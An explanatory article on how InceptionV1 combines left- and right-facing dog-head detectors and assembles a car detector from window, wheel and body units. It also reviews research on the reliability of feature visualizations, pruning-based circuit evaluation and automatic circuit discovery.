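# The Dog-Head and Car Detector Circuits in InceptionV1

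## The network and how its weights were read

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. Its dog-head circuit combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads into neurons that fire for both. Its car circuit combines detectors for windows, wheels and bodywork into a car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company OpenAI, described both circuits as algorithms that a person can read off the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Reading these algorithms takes some knowledge of how such a network computes and some trust in the pictures that researchers use to name its parts.

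### InceptionV1

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of grids of numbers. Each layer has a set of channels, and each channel holds one number for every position in the grid. To get the number at one position, the network takes a small window of the layer below (for example, 3 by 3 positions across all of that layer's channels), multiplies each value in the window by a weight, and adds up the products and a constant. It uses the same weights at every position, so a channel that detects eyes detects them anywhere in the picture. The sum then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activity in the earlier channel therefore excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Papers on circuits use "neuron" and "unit" for a whole channel, and a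 unit "fires" when its value rises above zero.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described InceptionV1, which they called GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). The network has 22 layers with weights. It takes a 224×224-pixel colour image and returns scores for 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nine modules, named 3a, 3b, 4a to 4e, 5a and 5b, make up most of the network. Each module passes its input through four parallel branches and stacks the results. The first branch is a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position separately. The second contains a 3×3 convolution, and the third contains a 5×5 convolution. The fourth takes the largest value in a small window (max pooling) and then applies a 1×1 convolution.

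Large convolutions over many channels take a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a 1×1 convolution before the 3×3 and 5×5 ones to reduce the number of channels. Module 4c, which contains the car detector, receives 512 channels on a 14×14 grid. Its 5×5 branch reduces these to 24 channels, then computes 64 new ones from them. Both steps end in a ReLU, which makes the weights harder to read.

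Circuits researchers call module 4c the layer "mixed4c" and number the channels in each layer, so 4b:409 is channel 409 of layer mixed4b. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to Distill, the online journal that published the essay.

### From pictures to weights

A reader can't interpret a weight between two hidden channels without knowing what the channels detect. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah therefore split the work into two steps: understanding the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them.

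To study the neurons, the team relied first on two kinds of picture. Dataset examples are real photographs that make a unit fire. Feature visualizations are generated by a program that starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything recognizable. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) described the usual remedies, which include penalizing high frequencies and randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step. They argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs.

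Unit 4b:409 shows why both sorts of picture are useful. Photographs of dogs make it fire, but as Olah pointed out, they would also activate a snout detector with a wide field of view or a detector for some fur texture found only on heads. The optimized image had snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement, which suggests a dog-head detector. For unit 143 of mixed4a, a single optimized image was misleading. It had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several optimized images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and the dataset examples included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur. The unit responds mostly to fur texture.

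After naming a unit, the researcher names the neurons in the previous layer the same way, then examines the weights between them. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights* that the weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid called the weight map. If a 5×5 map has large positive values in its top rows, the later unit fires more when the earlier feature appears above the centre of its window. Each unit has hundreds of inputs, and the team mostly looked at those with the largest weights.

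In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, the 1×1 squeeze stands between the two named layers. Write *x<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) for input channel *i* at position *p*, *A* for the 1×1 weights and *B* for the weights of the larger convolution, and leave out the constants. The branch computes

$$h_k(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i A_{ki}\,x_i(p)\Big),\qquad y_j(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{d}\sum_k B_{jk}(d)\,h_k(p+d)\Big),$$

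where *d* runs over the offsets in the window. Dropping the first ReLU turns the two steps into one, with weights

$$W_{ji}(d)=\sum_k B_{jk}(d)\,A_{ki}.$$

For the 5×5 branch of mixed4c, *k* runs over the 24 squeezed channels, *i* over the 512 inputs and *d* over the 25 offsets. The maps in Olah and colleagues' essay are these products, which, as they acknowledge, ignore one ReLU. The product is accurate as long as the squeezed channels stay above zero. When a channel falls below zero, the network passes on nothing from it, but the product still includes its contribution.

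Voss and colleagues defend the shortcut because squeezed channels often mix several features and are hard to name. They also give a case where multiplying out weights is misleading. Unit 345 of mixed3b detects boundaries by a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. When its weights are traced back two layers, the excitation from one direction cancels the inhibition from the other, so the map is nearly blank even though the unit depends heavily on those inputs. This example skips a whole layer of named neurons, a bigger jump than skipping a squeeze, but in both cases the error arises because multiplying the weights ignores the activation function between layers. Olah and colleagues did not report how often the squeezed channels behind the dog and car maps fall below zero, so the size of the error there is unknown.

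### The claims and the standard of evidence

The two circuits served as examples for a larger thesis, which Olah and colleagues stated as three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions (weighted combinations of neurons, often single neurons), and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study just as rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They called all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They also described their evidence for universality as anecdotal.

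"Zoom In" makes its most thorough case for a family of units in mixed3b that detect curves, which are simpler than dogs or cars. It presents seven kinds of evidence for these curve detectors and recommends using the same kinds to study features in general.

1. Feature visualization: images optimized to excite the units reliably contain curves.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that excite a unit most contain curves at the expected angle, and weaker responses go with less perfect curves.
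3. Synthetic examples: the units fire for drawn curves near the expected angle, and do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning: as a photograph rotates, one unit falls silent and the unit for the next angle takes over, until the family has covered the full circle.
5. Implementation: the weights leading into a unit amount to a recognizable method for detecting curves.
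6. Use: the later units that draw on curve detectors detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Handwritten circuits: when the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory, the resulting units closely mimicked the originals.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" acknowledges that even all seven tests together would not rule out that a detector also responds to some other, rare stimulus. For the dog-head detector, it shows a visualization and dataset examples, and suggests rendering dog heads from a 3D model as a further test. It describes several of the tests as laborious for such high-level features and expects to rely more on arguments from the weights.

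Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision (the first few layers). The dog and car circuits lie mostly beyond those layers. Some of the remaining neurons were polysemantic, firing for several unrelated things, so no single name fits them.

### How far the pictures can be trusted

Reading a weight map depends on the labels given to the two units it connects, so a wrong label leads to a wrong account of the circuit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built networks in which feature visualization gives wrong labels, including an altered InceptionV1. They took a unit that fires for feathers and another that fires for, say, donuts, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images that arise during optimization.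 The classifier's output pushes one of two intermediate units below zero, and the ReLU then sets that unit to zero. As a result, a new unit copies the feather unit on photographs and the donut unit on synthetic images, so its visualization shows a donut even though it detects feathers in normal use. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the entire last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

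Researchers manipulated the feature visualizations of ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, without using a separate classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that activate only at those extreme levels. All 512 units of one layer then produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

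Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) observe in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that anyone who inspects the architecture can spot such additions. Their attack only retrains existing weights, changing how a unit responds to the artificial images that the optimizer passes through after starting from noise. It gave the visualization of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" unit the eyes and coat of a Dalmatian, while accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%. Dataset examples exposed the manipulation because the photographs that activated the unit most strongly still reflected its original meaning as a group, although one Dalmatian rose to the top.

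Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, removed that safeguard. Their first attack, ProxPulse, retrains a network so that images close to a few chosen photographs strongly excite every unit in a layer. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the optimized images and the photographs that most excited each unit changed completely, while accuracy fell only from about 56.5% to 56.0%. The ranking of images by how strongly they excited each unit stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.746. In AlexNet's fourth layer and in ResNet-50 the correlation turned negative, so the pictures there may have changed because the units themselves changed.

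The same team then extracted circuits from the altered AlexNet with an automatic method that scores each small filter by its influence on a chosen unit and discards those with low scores. These circuits partly withstood ProxPulse: in the one they examined most closely, at least half the channels in each earlier layer remained. A second attack, CircuitBreaker, targeted the scores directly, lowering the rank of the top filters while preserving the chosen unit's visualization. AlexNet kept about the same accuracy, but the extraction returned a largely different set of channels, which Nanfack and colleagues also found plausible. They attacked ten units in each of three layers, one at a time, and had less success when they attacked several circuits at once.

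These experiments show that a network can behave normally on photographs while its feature visualizations, and even a circuit extracted from it, are misleading. They don't measure how often this happens in networks that nobody has tampered with, like the one OpenAI's team studied. CircuitBreaker also targets an automatic scoring rule, whereas people found the dog and car circuits by inspecting weight maps.

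More direct evidence from the ordinary InceptionV1 is mixed. Geirhos and colleagues fed the visualization of each output unit back through the unaltered network and compared the activity in every layer with the activity that photographs of the same class produce. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the match was about as poor as between photographs of unrelated classes. It improved only in the last third. They accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in low-level detail, but they expected agreement in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. They recommend using visualizations to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with dataset examples. They tested only output units, because the right answer is known in advance for those, so their results don't establish how well the visualization of a middle-layer unit such as 4b:409 would match.

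They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which inputs excite a unit most and least is not enough to predict whether a new image will bring its activation closer to the maximum or the minimum. The theorem applies to someone who has only those images, whereas OpenAI's team also had the weights.

People learn something about a unit from its feature visualizations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked participants which of two photographs would strongly excite a given InceptionV1 unit. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images as a guide and 92% with dataset examples, against 50% for guessing. The choice was easy because the paired photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. In a harder task from Zimmermann,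 Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people predicted how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. They scored 68% with visualizations and 60% without pictures, a small gain for a technique promoted mainly for revealing causes. InceptionV1 may also be a favourable case, since Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, compared nine models and found none of the modern ones easier to interpret than InceptionV1.

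Recent work continues this criticism but also tries to improve the tools. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, still found many optimized images unrecognizable, and steered the optimizer towards the statistics of real photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, also criticize the use of dataset examples. They argue that choosing photographs by a cutoff favours those that barely pass it, and that a slightly different cutoff can make a feature seem to mean something else. They demonstrated this bias on simulated data and tried their alternative on DINOv3, a much newer vision model, so the size of the bias in InceptionV1 has not been measured. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats a neuron's name as a guess and tests it on new images made to fit the name, much as Olah's team had done with drawn curves and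 had proposed to do with rendered dog heads.

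## How left-facing and right-facing dog heads are combined

In his 2020 talk, Olah argued from feature visualization and dataset examples that unit 4b:409 detects whole dog heads, not just snouts or fur. These are two of the seven kinds of evidence the team gathered for curve detectors. For dog heads, Olah and colleagues added two more by examining which earlier units feed the detectors and which later units use them. They reported no test with rendered heads, and did not rotate a dog through successive views to check whether one detector stops firing as another starts. The team rebuilt hundreds of units with handwritten weights, but according to Olah that work led up to the curve detectors, not to dog heads. The case for the dog-head circuit therefore depends heavily on the weights.

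### Two mirrored pathways

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. The main dog-head circuit diagram in Olah and colleagues' essay contains 14 of these units, in four successive layers.

| Layer | Units in the diagram |
|---|---|
| mixed3b | 303, 404 |
| mixed4a | 222, 234, 308, 325 |
| mixed4b | 384, 409, 418, 429, 431, 443 |
| mixed4c | 254, 407 |

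The network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads across three layers. Each unit in one pathway has a mirror-image counterpart in the other, and the pathways inhibit each other at each step. The circuit ends with units that respond to both directions. Some of the combining happens before the last layer. Unit 4b:418 already combines head detectors from mixed4a, while other units in mixed4b still keep the two directions separate.

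Units 4b:429 and 4b:443 are among those that keep left-facing and right-facing heads separate. One detects a left-facing head with a neck and the other a right-facing one, and both receive input from the head detectors 4a:222 and 4a:308. A left-facing dog's head is to the left of its neck, so the left-facing unit should respond to a left-facing head only in the left part of its window. In the weight maps, a head does excite each unit only on the correct side.

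Unit 4b:418 combines the two directions, with input from 4a:222, 4a:234, 4a:235 and 4a:308. In the maps leading into it, the regions of positive weight extend from the centre of the window in different directions, depending on which way the head faces. The middle of a left-facing head lies to the right of its snout, while the middle of a right-facing head lies to the left. The network shifts the weights to match, so the snouts of both heads fall on the same point.

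*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) revisits this step and points out that the weight map for one direction is roughly the mirror image of the map for the other. The paper treats this as a case of equivariance. A layer *f* is equivariant to a transformation *g*, such as mirroring, if *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*), meaning that transforming the image has the same effect as rearranging the layer's activity.

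A short calculation shows what flipped weights achieve. Let *L*(*p*) and *R*(*p*) be the activity of a left-head and a right-head channel at position *p*, and let *F* flip a position from left to right. Leaving out the constants and the 1×1 squeeze, the joining unit computes

$$y(p)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_d \big[W_L(d)\,L(p+d)+W_R(d)\,R(p+d)\big]\Big),\qquad W_R(d)=W_L(Fd).$$

Mirroring the photograph replaces *L*(*p*) with *R*(*Fp*) and *R*(*p*) with *L*(*Fp*). Because the weights flip too, the sum at *p* equals the sum the original photograph produced at *Fp*. The response moves to the mirrored position but keeps its size, so the unit detects the head equally well whichever way it faces. Real weights satisfy the condition only approximately.

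### XOR, OR or a jumble of parts

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases", and add that mutual inhibition gives the circuit some of the properties of XOR. In logic, XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, whereas OR is also true when both are. An invented example shows how the strength of the inhibition decides between them. Let *L* and *R* be 1 when a left-facing or right-facing head is present and 0 otherwise, and let *w* be the strength of the inhibition:

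$$L'=\mathrm{ReLU}(L-wR),\qquad R'=\mathrm{ReLU}(R-wL),\qquad U=L'+R'.$$

Either head alone gives *U* = 1. When both heads are present and *w* = 1, they cancel each other and *U* = 0, so the circuit computes XOR. When both are present and *w* = 0.5, each keeps half its strength and the halves add up to 1, so the circuit computes OR.

Inhibition also helps when the signals are less clear. Suppose a head turned slightly to the left gives *L* = 1 and *R* = 0.4. With *w* = 0.5, *L'* is 0.8 and *R'* is 0, so the later layers receive only the left-facing signal. Olah and colleagues describe this as sharpening the contrast between the pathways.

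"Zoom In" doesn't report how the units respond when left-facing and right-facing heads appear in the same place, so it's unclear which setting of *w* the network resembles more. A photograph with two dogs at opposite ends wouldn't test this, because the weights only cover a small window, so the two heads would excite the units at different positions.

A network could ignore direction much more simply by checking that the parts of a head are present somewhere in the window. Let *E*, *S* and *F* now stand for eyes, snout and fur, each equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *J* = ReLU(*E* + *S* + *F* − 2). This jumble detector fires whenever all three parts appear, in any arrangement.

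| In the window | *U* with *w* = 1 | *U* with *w* = 0.5 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-facing head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right-facing head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both heads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes, snout and fur, scrambled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The designs respond alike to ordinary photographs of one dog but differently to scrambled heads. Olah and colleagues thought the network could easily have learned a jumble of left-facing and right-facing parts, and were "somewhat surprised" that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps during training, had separated the two directions instead.

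Olah and colleagues also note that parts of heads influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right units, which weakens the contrast. In the invented example, this is like replacing *U* with *U* + *cJ* for some positive number *c*, so a scrambled head would produce a response of *c* instead of zero. They gave no estimate of how much these direct pathways contribute, so the two-pathway account may explain most of a head detector's response or only part of it.

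### Removing a unit

A weight map shows how one unit can affect another, but not how much the network's answers depend on that effect. Olah addressed this in the talk with an ablation, which sets a unit to zero to see what changes. When the team removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The result fits the circuit, since setting *R'* to zero in the invented example removes the response to a right-facing head and leaves the response to a left-facing one unchanged. The result also suggests that the direct pathways could not make up for the loss, at least in the images used.

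Olah's slides don't report how many images the team tested, how far accuracy fell, or whether left-facing animals were still labeled correctly. They also don't compare the result with removing another unit from the same layer. If removing an unrelated unit caused as many errors, or if left-facing animals were mislabeled just as often, the test would provide little evidence about direction.

Olah and colleagues planned a later article to analyse the circuit in depth and test their theory by editing the weights, but it isn't among the nine articles that Distill lists in its circuits series. Distill went on hiatus in July 2021. Existing series were allowed to continue (Distill, 2021), but the hiatus has since become indefinite. The closest published follow-up is the equivariance article, which shows the flipped weights but no ablation of the dog-head units.

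### Why training produces mirrored detectors

The dog-head circuit is one of many in InceptionV1 that involve mirrored pairs. Olah and colleagues found that in the middle layers, rotated copies of a feature become less prominent and horizontally flipped pairs become prevalent. Their examples include detectors for snouts, S-shaped curves and a person beside an animal. In one unit of the person-and-animal pair, human detectors excite one side of the window and inhibit the other, while dog detectors mostly do the reverse. The second unit has the same pattern flipped. Later researchers have tried to explain why such pairs are common.

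One explanation involves the training task. Some neurons in the macaque brain respond alike to left and right profiles of a face but differently to a frontal view. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier, by showing it 225 computer-rendered objects from nine angles each. Their index compared the differences between views before and after left and right were swapped. For faces, animals and several other categories, the index stayed below 0.1 in the convolutional layers, then rose above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, which combines information from the whole image. This jump did not occur in an untrained AlexNet.

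Replacing the fully connected layer with an average over positions gave a similar result. Farzmahdi and colleagues concluded that the convolutional layers had already become approximately equivariant to reflection. If mirroring an image only mirrors each channel's map, the map's average stays the same.

To find out what caused this, they trained networks of the same design on different data and tested them on the rendered objects:

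- Photographs of ten kinds of roughly symmetrical object, such as cars and dogs, produced strong mirror symmetry for faces, although faces weren't one of the categories.
- Photographs of house numbers, most of which are asymmetrical digits, produced very little.
- House numbers with half the images mirrored, where a backwards 7 still counted as a 7, brought the symmetry back.
- The same images, with backwards digits as ten extra categories, removed it again.

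The last two networks were trained on the same pictures, so the difference came from the labels. A network develops the symmetry when it has to give an object and its mirror image the same label. InceptionV1 has to do this for dogs, because a dog's breed doesn't depend on which way it faces.

This explains why a network would come to ignore direction, but not why it would detect each direction separately first. The AlexNet units that Farzmahdi and colleagues examined look more like the jumble detector. When they kept only the patches of an image that mattered most and shuffled them, the units' mirror-symmetric tuning largely survived, so the overall arrangement of the patches mattered little. Individual patches could still contain some information about direction, such as a nose in profile. The units were also in a fully connected layer, whereas the dog-head circuit combines the two directions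 within the convolutional layers.

That study's measure of equivariance doesn't suit mirrored pairs either, because it flips each channel's map without swapping channels. Mirroring the image moves activity between the left-head and right-head channels, which would count against equivariance.

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) allowed for such exchanges by treating a layer as equivariant to flipping if mirroring all its weight maps has the same effect as reordering its input and output channels. For the join at 4b:418, the reordering swaps the left-head and right-head inputs and leaves the output in place, which is the condition *W<sub>R</sub>*(*d*) = *W<sub>L</sub>*(*Fd*) above.

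They conjectured that most convolutional networks come close to this condition if an image and its mirror image are equally likely in training. Training a network with mirrored starting weights and mirrored photographs produces an exact mirror image of the network that the originals would have produced, and both outcomes are equally likely. Rahim Entezari and colleagues had already conjectured that networks trained on the same data are nearly the same apart from the order of their channels. If that's true, a network should also nearly match its own mirror image after reordering, so most of its channels should either have a mirrored counterpart or be symmetrical.

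Bökman and Kahl tested the idea by averaging the weights of a trained network with those of its reordered mirror image. If the two matched poorly, the averaged network should work badly. For two versions of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy fell by 2.9 and 4.4 percentage points, whereas other researchers had reported a loss of 20 points from averaging two separately trained ResNet50s. The loss almost vanished when Bökman and Kahl added a training penalty for treating an image and its mirror image differently. Networks trained without labels matched their reordered mirror images less well, even though their training included flipped images.

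These are scores for whole networks, so they can't confirm any particular pair of detectors. Bökman and Kahl also showed that the pattern isn't inevitable. If an important feature appears in both directions in every image, a small network can save capacity by detecting only one direction, though this would fail for photographs of a single dog.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, January 2026) proves that if a whole network respects a symmetry, its individual layers must respect it too, provided that the network's weights are "identifiable". Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by changes that cancel out between layers, such as reordering the hidden units.

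The proof is easiest to follow for a classifier that gives every image and its mirror image the same scores. Mirroring the weights of its first layer has the same effect as mirroring the image, so the scores don't change. The original and mirrored weights therefore compute the same function. By assumption, a reordering of the hidden units or a similar change must turn one set of weights into the other, and that change is the symmetry of the hidden layers.

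The theorem doesn't yet apply to InceptionV1. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with some other activation functions, but for deep ReLU networks it remains an open problem. ReLU is difficult because ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, which lets a pair of units pass a signal through unchanged. The theorem also assumes exact symmetry, while real classifiers only approximate it. In Bökman and Kahl's two ordinary ResNet50s, the outputs for an image and its mirror image differed by 23% and 28% relative to their size.

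Even where the theorem holds, it does not determine which form the symmetry takes. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to respect mirroring and found both mirrored pairs and individually symmetrical filters. A jumble detector would satisfy the theorem as well as a left–right pair would. The later work has made mirrored pairs less surprising in general, but it doesn't explain why training kept left-facing and right-facing dog heads separate for three layers before joining them.

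### Left-facing and right-facing animals in learned features

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) found a similar arrangement with a different method, sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to represent a layer's activity as a few active features from a large set. Bozoukov trained them on layers mixed4a to mixed4e, with 32 features active at a time, and looked for connections between the features of successive layers.

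In the search, Bozoukov first took the activation vector (all the channel values at one grid position) most related to a chosen feature and set it to zero. He then found the vector in the next layer that changed most. Finally, he used cosine similarity, a measure of the angle between two vectors, to identify the feature whose direction best matched that vector.

In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b both lead to a single animal feature in mixed4c. That feature leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The mixed4b features lie mainly in the 5×5 branch, and neurons in the 5×5 branch account for about 40% of the mixed4c feature.

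The step from mixed4b to mixed4c resembles the last join in the 2020 circuit, and Bozoukov found it without starting from hand-labelled neurons. But this is a single illustrated circuit made of learned features, so it doesn't confirm the roles of particular units such as 4b:429 or 4c:407. Setting a whole vector to zero also removes everything else the layer detected at that position, so the effect is hard to attribute to direction alone. Bozoukov gives no effect sizes and didn't test whether the left-facing and right-facing features inhibit each other.

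His descriptions of the mixed4c feature also differ. The illustration's caption calls it a detector for animal faces, while the main text says it responds to animals near the bottom of the image. A detector for faces pointing in either direction would closely resemble the dog-head units, but a feature that mainly tracks an animal's position would resemble them less.

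## How windows, wheels and bodywork make a car detector

The car circuit is shorter than the dog-head circuit. The network assembles a car from its parts in a single step, from layer mixed4b to layer mixed4c. Three units in mixed4b feed the car detector, 4c:447. In Olah and colleagues' diagram, 4b:237 detects windows, 4b:373 detects wheels and 4b:491 detects car bodies.

The car detector belongs to the module's 5×5 branch, so each of its weight maps covers a patch of 25 positions. Windows excite the detector when they appear in the upper part of the patch and inhibit it when they appear in the lower part. Wheels do the reverse. Car bodies excite it, especially near the bottom.

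### Scoring the parts by position

An invented detector shows what this arrangement achieves. Let *G* stand for windows (glass), *H* for wheels and *B* for bodywork, each equal to 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. The subscripts give the half of the patch:

$$s = G_{\text{top}} - G_{\text{bottom}} + H_{\text{bottom}} - H_{\text{top}} + B,\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{ReLU}(s).$$

An upright car has windows at the top, wheels at the bottom and a body, so it scores 3. An upside-down car gets 1 for its body but loses 2 for its misplaced windows and wheels, and the ReLU turns the resulting −1 into 0.

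Two simpler designs are useful for comparison. One keeps the positions but drops the inhibition, giving *G*<sub>top</sub> + *H*<sub>bottom</sub> + *B*. The other ignores position and adds a point for each kind of part that appears anywhere in the patch.

| In the patch | Full score after ReLU | No inhibition | Position ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright car | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upside-down car | 0 | 1 | 3 |
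| Office block, windows from top to bottom | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle, wheels at the bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Excitation alone favours the upright car, and inhibition widens the gap. Few photographs show a car on its roof, so in practice inhibition probably matters more for rejecting things like the office block. The bicycle still scores 1 in every design. Adding the constant omitted here, with a value of −1, would lower the bicycle's score to 0 and leave the upright car with 2.

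Olah and colleagues do not report testing 4c:447 on upside-down cars or on car parts in the wrong places. The weights imply that it would respond weakly to both unless its other inputs compensate.

### Three inputs out of 512

The diagram shows three of the car detector's 512 weight maps, or 75 of its 12,800 weights. The team did not study the many small weights, and *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knew how much they mattered.

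Small weights can add up. Suppose the three main inputs contribute 1 each and the other 509 contribute 0.01 each. If all the small contributions have the same sign, they total 5.09, more than the main three together, and the three-part account is badly incomplete. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically leave about 0.2, so the account is nearly complete. The diagram would look the same in both cases.

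Voss and colleagues also examined a car neuron using all its inputs. At each position in the patch, they treated the weights from all the input channels as one direction and generated an image to match it. The resulting grid broadly shows windows above wheels, so the arrangement doesn't come from picking three maps that happen to show it. They note that the method can't show a position that responds to several very different things. It also doesn't show how much of the unit's response the windows and wheels account for.

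In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah compared the circuit to computer code. The weights define the car detector in terms of window, wheel and body detectors, and the feature visualizations are like suggestive variable names. To trust the definition, a researcher has to examine the earlier detectors in the same way, back to the pixels if necessary. Olah conceded that this is a lot of work.

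Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the car diagram as an example of the questions such drawings leave unanswered. Focusing on three maps ignores all the other connections into the unit. They asked what justifies that choice, and how much of the original car response the simplified circuit preserves. They also objected that the diagram only moves the problem back one layer, since it doesn't explain how the network detects wheels, windows or car bodies.

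### Measuring what survives

The researchers choose a unit and score every kernel (the weight map between two channels) in the earlier layers that can affect it. They keep the highest-scoring kernels and set the rest to zero, without retraining the network. If the unit still responds to photographs much as before, the remaining kernels are a good approximation of how the network computes that response.

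Everything depends on the score. The simplest candidate is the average size of a kernel's weights, which resembles the way OpenAI's team chose inputs. Hamblin and colleagues compared it with three scores that use gradients, which estimate how much the unit's response would change if some quantity inside the network changed slightly. The one they went on to use, ActGrad, is

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|,$$

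where *a<sub>h,w</sub>* is the kernel's output at one position, *f* is the unit's response, and *H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid.

Ranking connections by contribution can work better than ranking them by weight size. In a made-up example, a connection with a weight of 0.9 and an input of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.3 and an input of 2 contributes 0.6, so ranking by weight puts them in the wrong order. Over several layers, weight size can also mislead because a large kernel has little effect on the chosen unit if its signal reaches that unit only through a tiny weight.

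Hamblin and colleagues ran the comparison on AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG11 and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and on a second AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero. In each network they chose 60 units at random from the third convolutional layer onwards. They recorded each unit's responses to 2,000 photographs, two per ImageNet category, then pruned its inputs to 13 levels, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels. At each level they calculated the correlation between the original and pruned responses. Pruning by the gradient-based scores preserved the responses better than pruning by weight size, even in the AlexNet trained to have few large weights.

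Hamblin and colleagues pruned the circuit for one AlexNet unit, number 56 in the third convolutional layer, from 12,864 kernels to 13. The unit's responses stayed highly correlated with the original ones, and the circuit was now small enough to draw in full, back to the pixels. Its strongest path detects a magenta dot at the middle right of the unit's field of view, which is far simpler than the unit's ordinary feature visualization had suggested.

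This makes it plausible that a handful of connections account for most of a car detector's behaviour. But when the team pruned all 896 units in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers, some kept their responses with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others deteriorated quickly. Because the comparison across networks used random units, it doesn't show where 4c:447 falls in that range.

Correlation also stays at 1 if pruning doubles every response or adds the same amount to all of them. A pruned car detector could therefore score well while firing too strongly for everything, including the office block.

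### An automatic search for the car circuit

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, returned to the car circuit itself. Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, starts from photographs of a concept instead of a hand-picked unit. For a unit *m* in one layer and a unit *n* in the next, it calculates

$$\text{attr}_x(m,n)=|a_m(x)|\cdot\frac{\partial\,\lVert y_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)},$$

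where *a<sub>m</sub>*(*x*) is the earlier unit's activity on image *x* and ‖*y<sub>n</sub>*(*x*)‖<sub>2</sub> measures the overall size of the later unit's activity. A pair scores highly if the earlier unit is active and the later one is sensitive to it. The program averages the scores over all the images.

It then builds the circuit layer by layer. It starts with the first-layer units with the highest total scores, then adds the units in each later layer that have the strongest links to those already chosen. After that, it sweeps back and forth through the layers, choosing units again each time, until the selection stops changing.

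Rajaram and colleagues gave the program 100 ImageNet photographs, 25 each of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars, and had it keep five units in each of mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d. It found all four units of the original circuit. The other 11 units (two in mixed4b, four in mixed4c and five in mixed4d) also responded selectively to car features.

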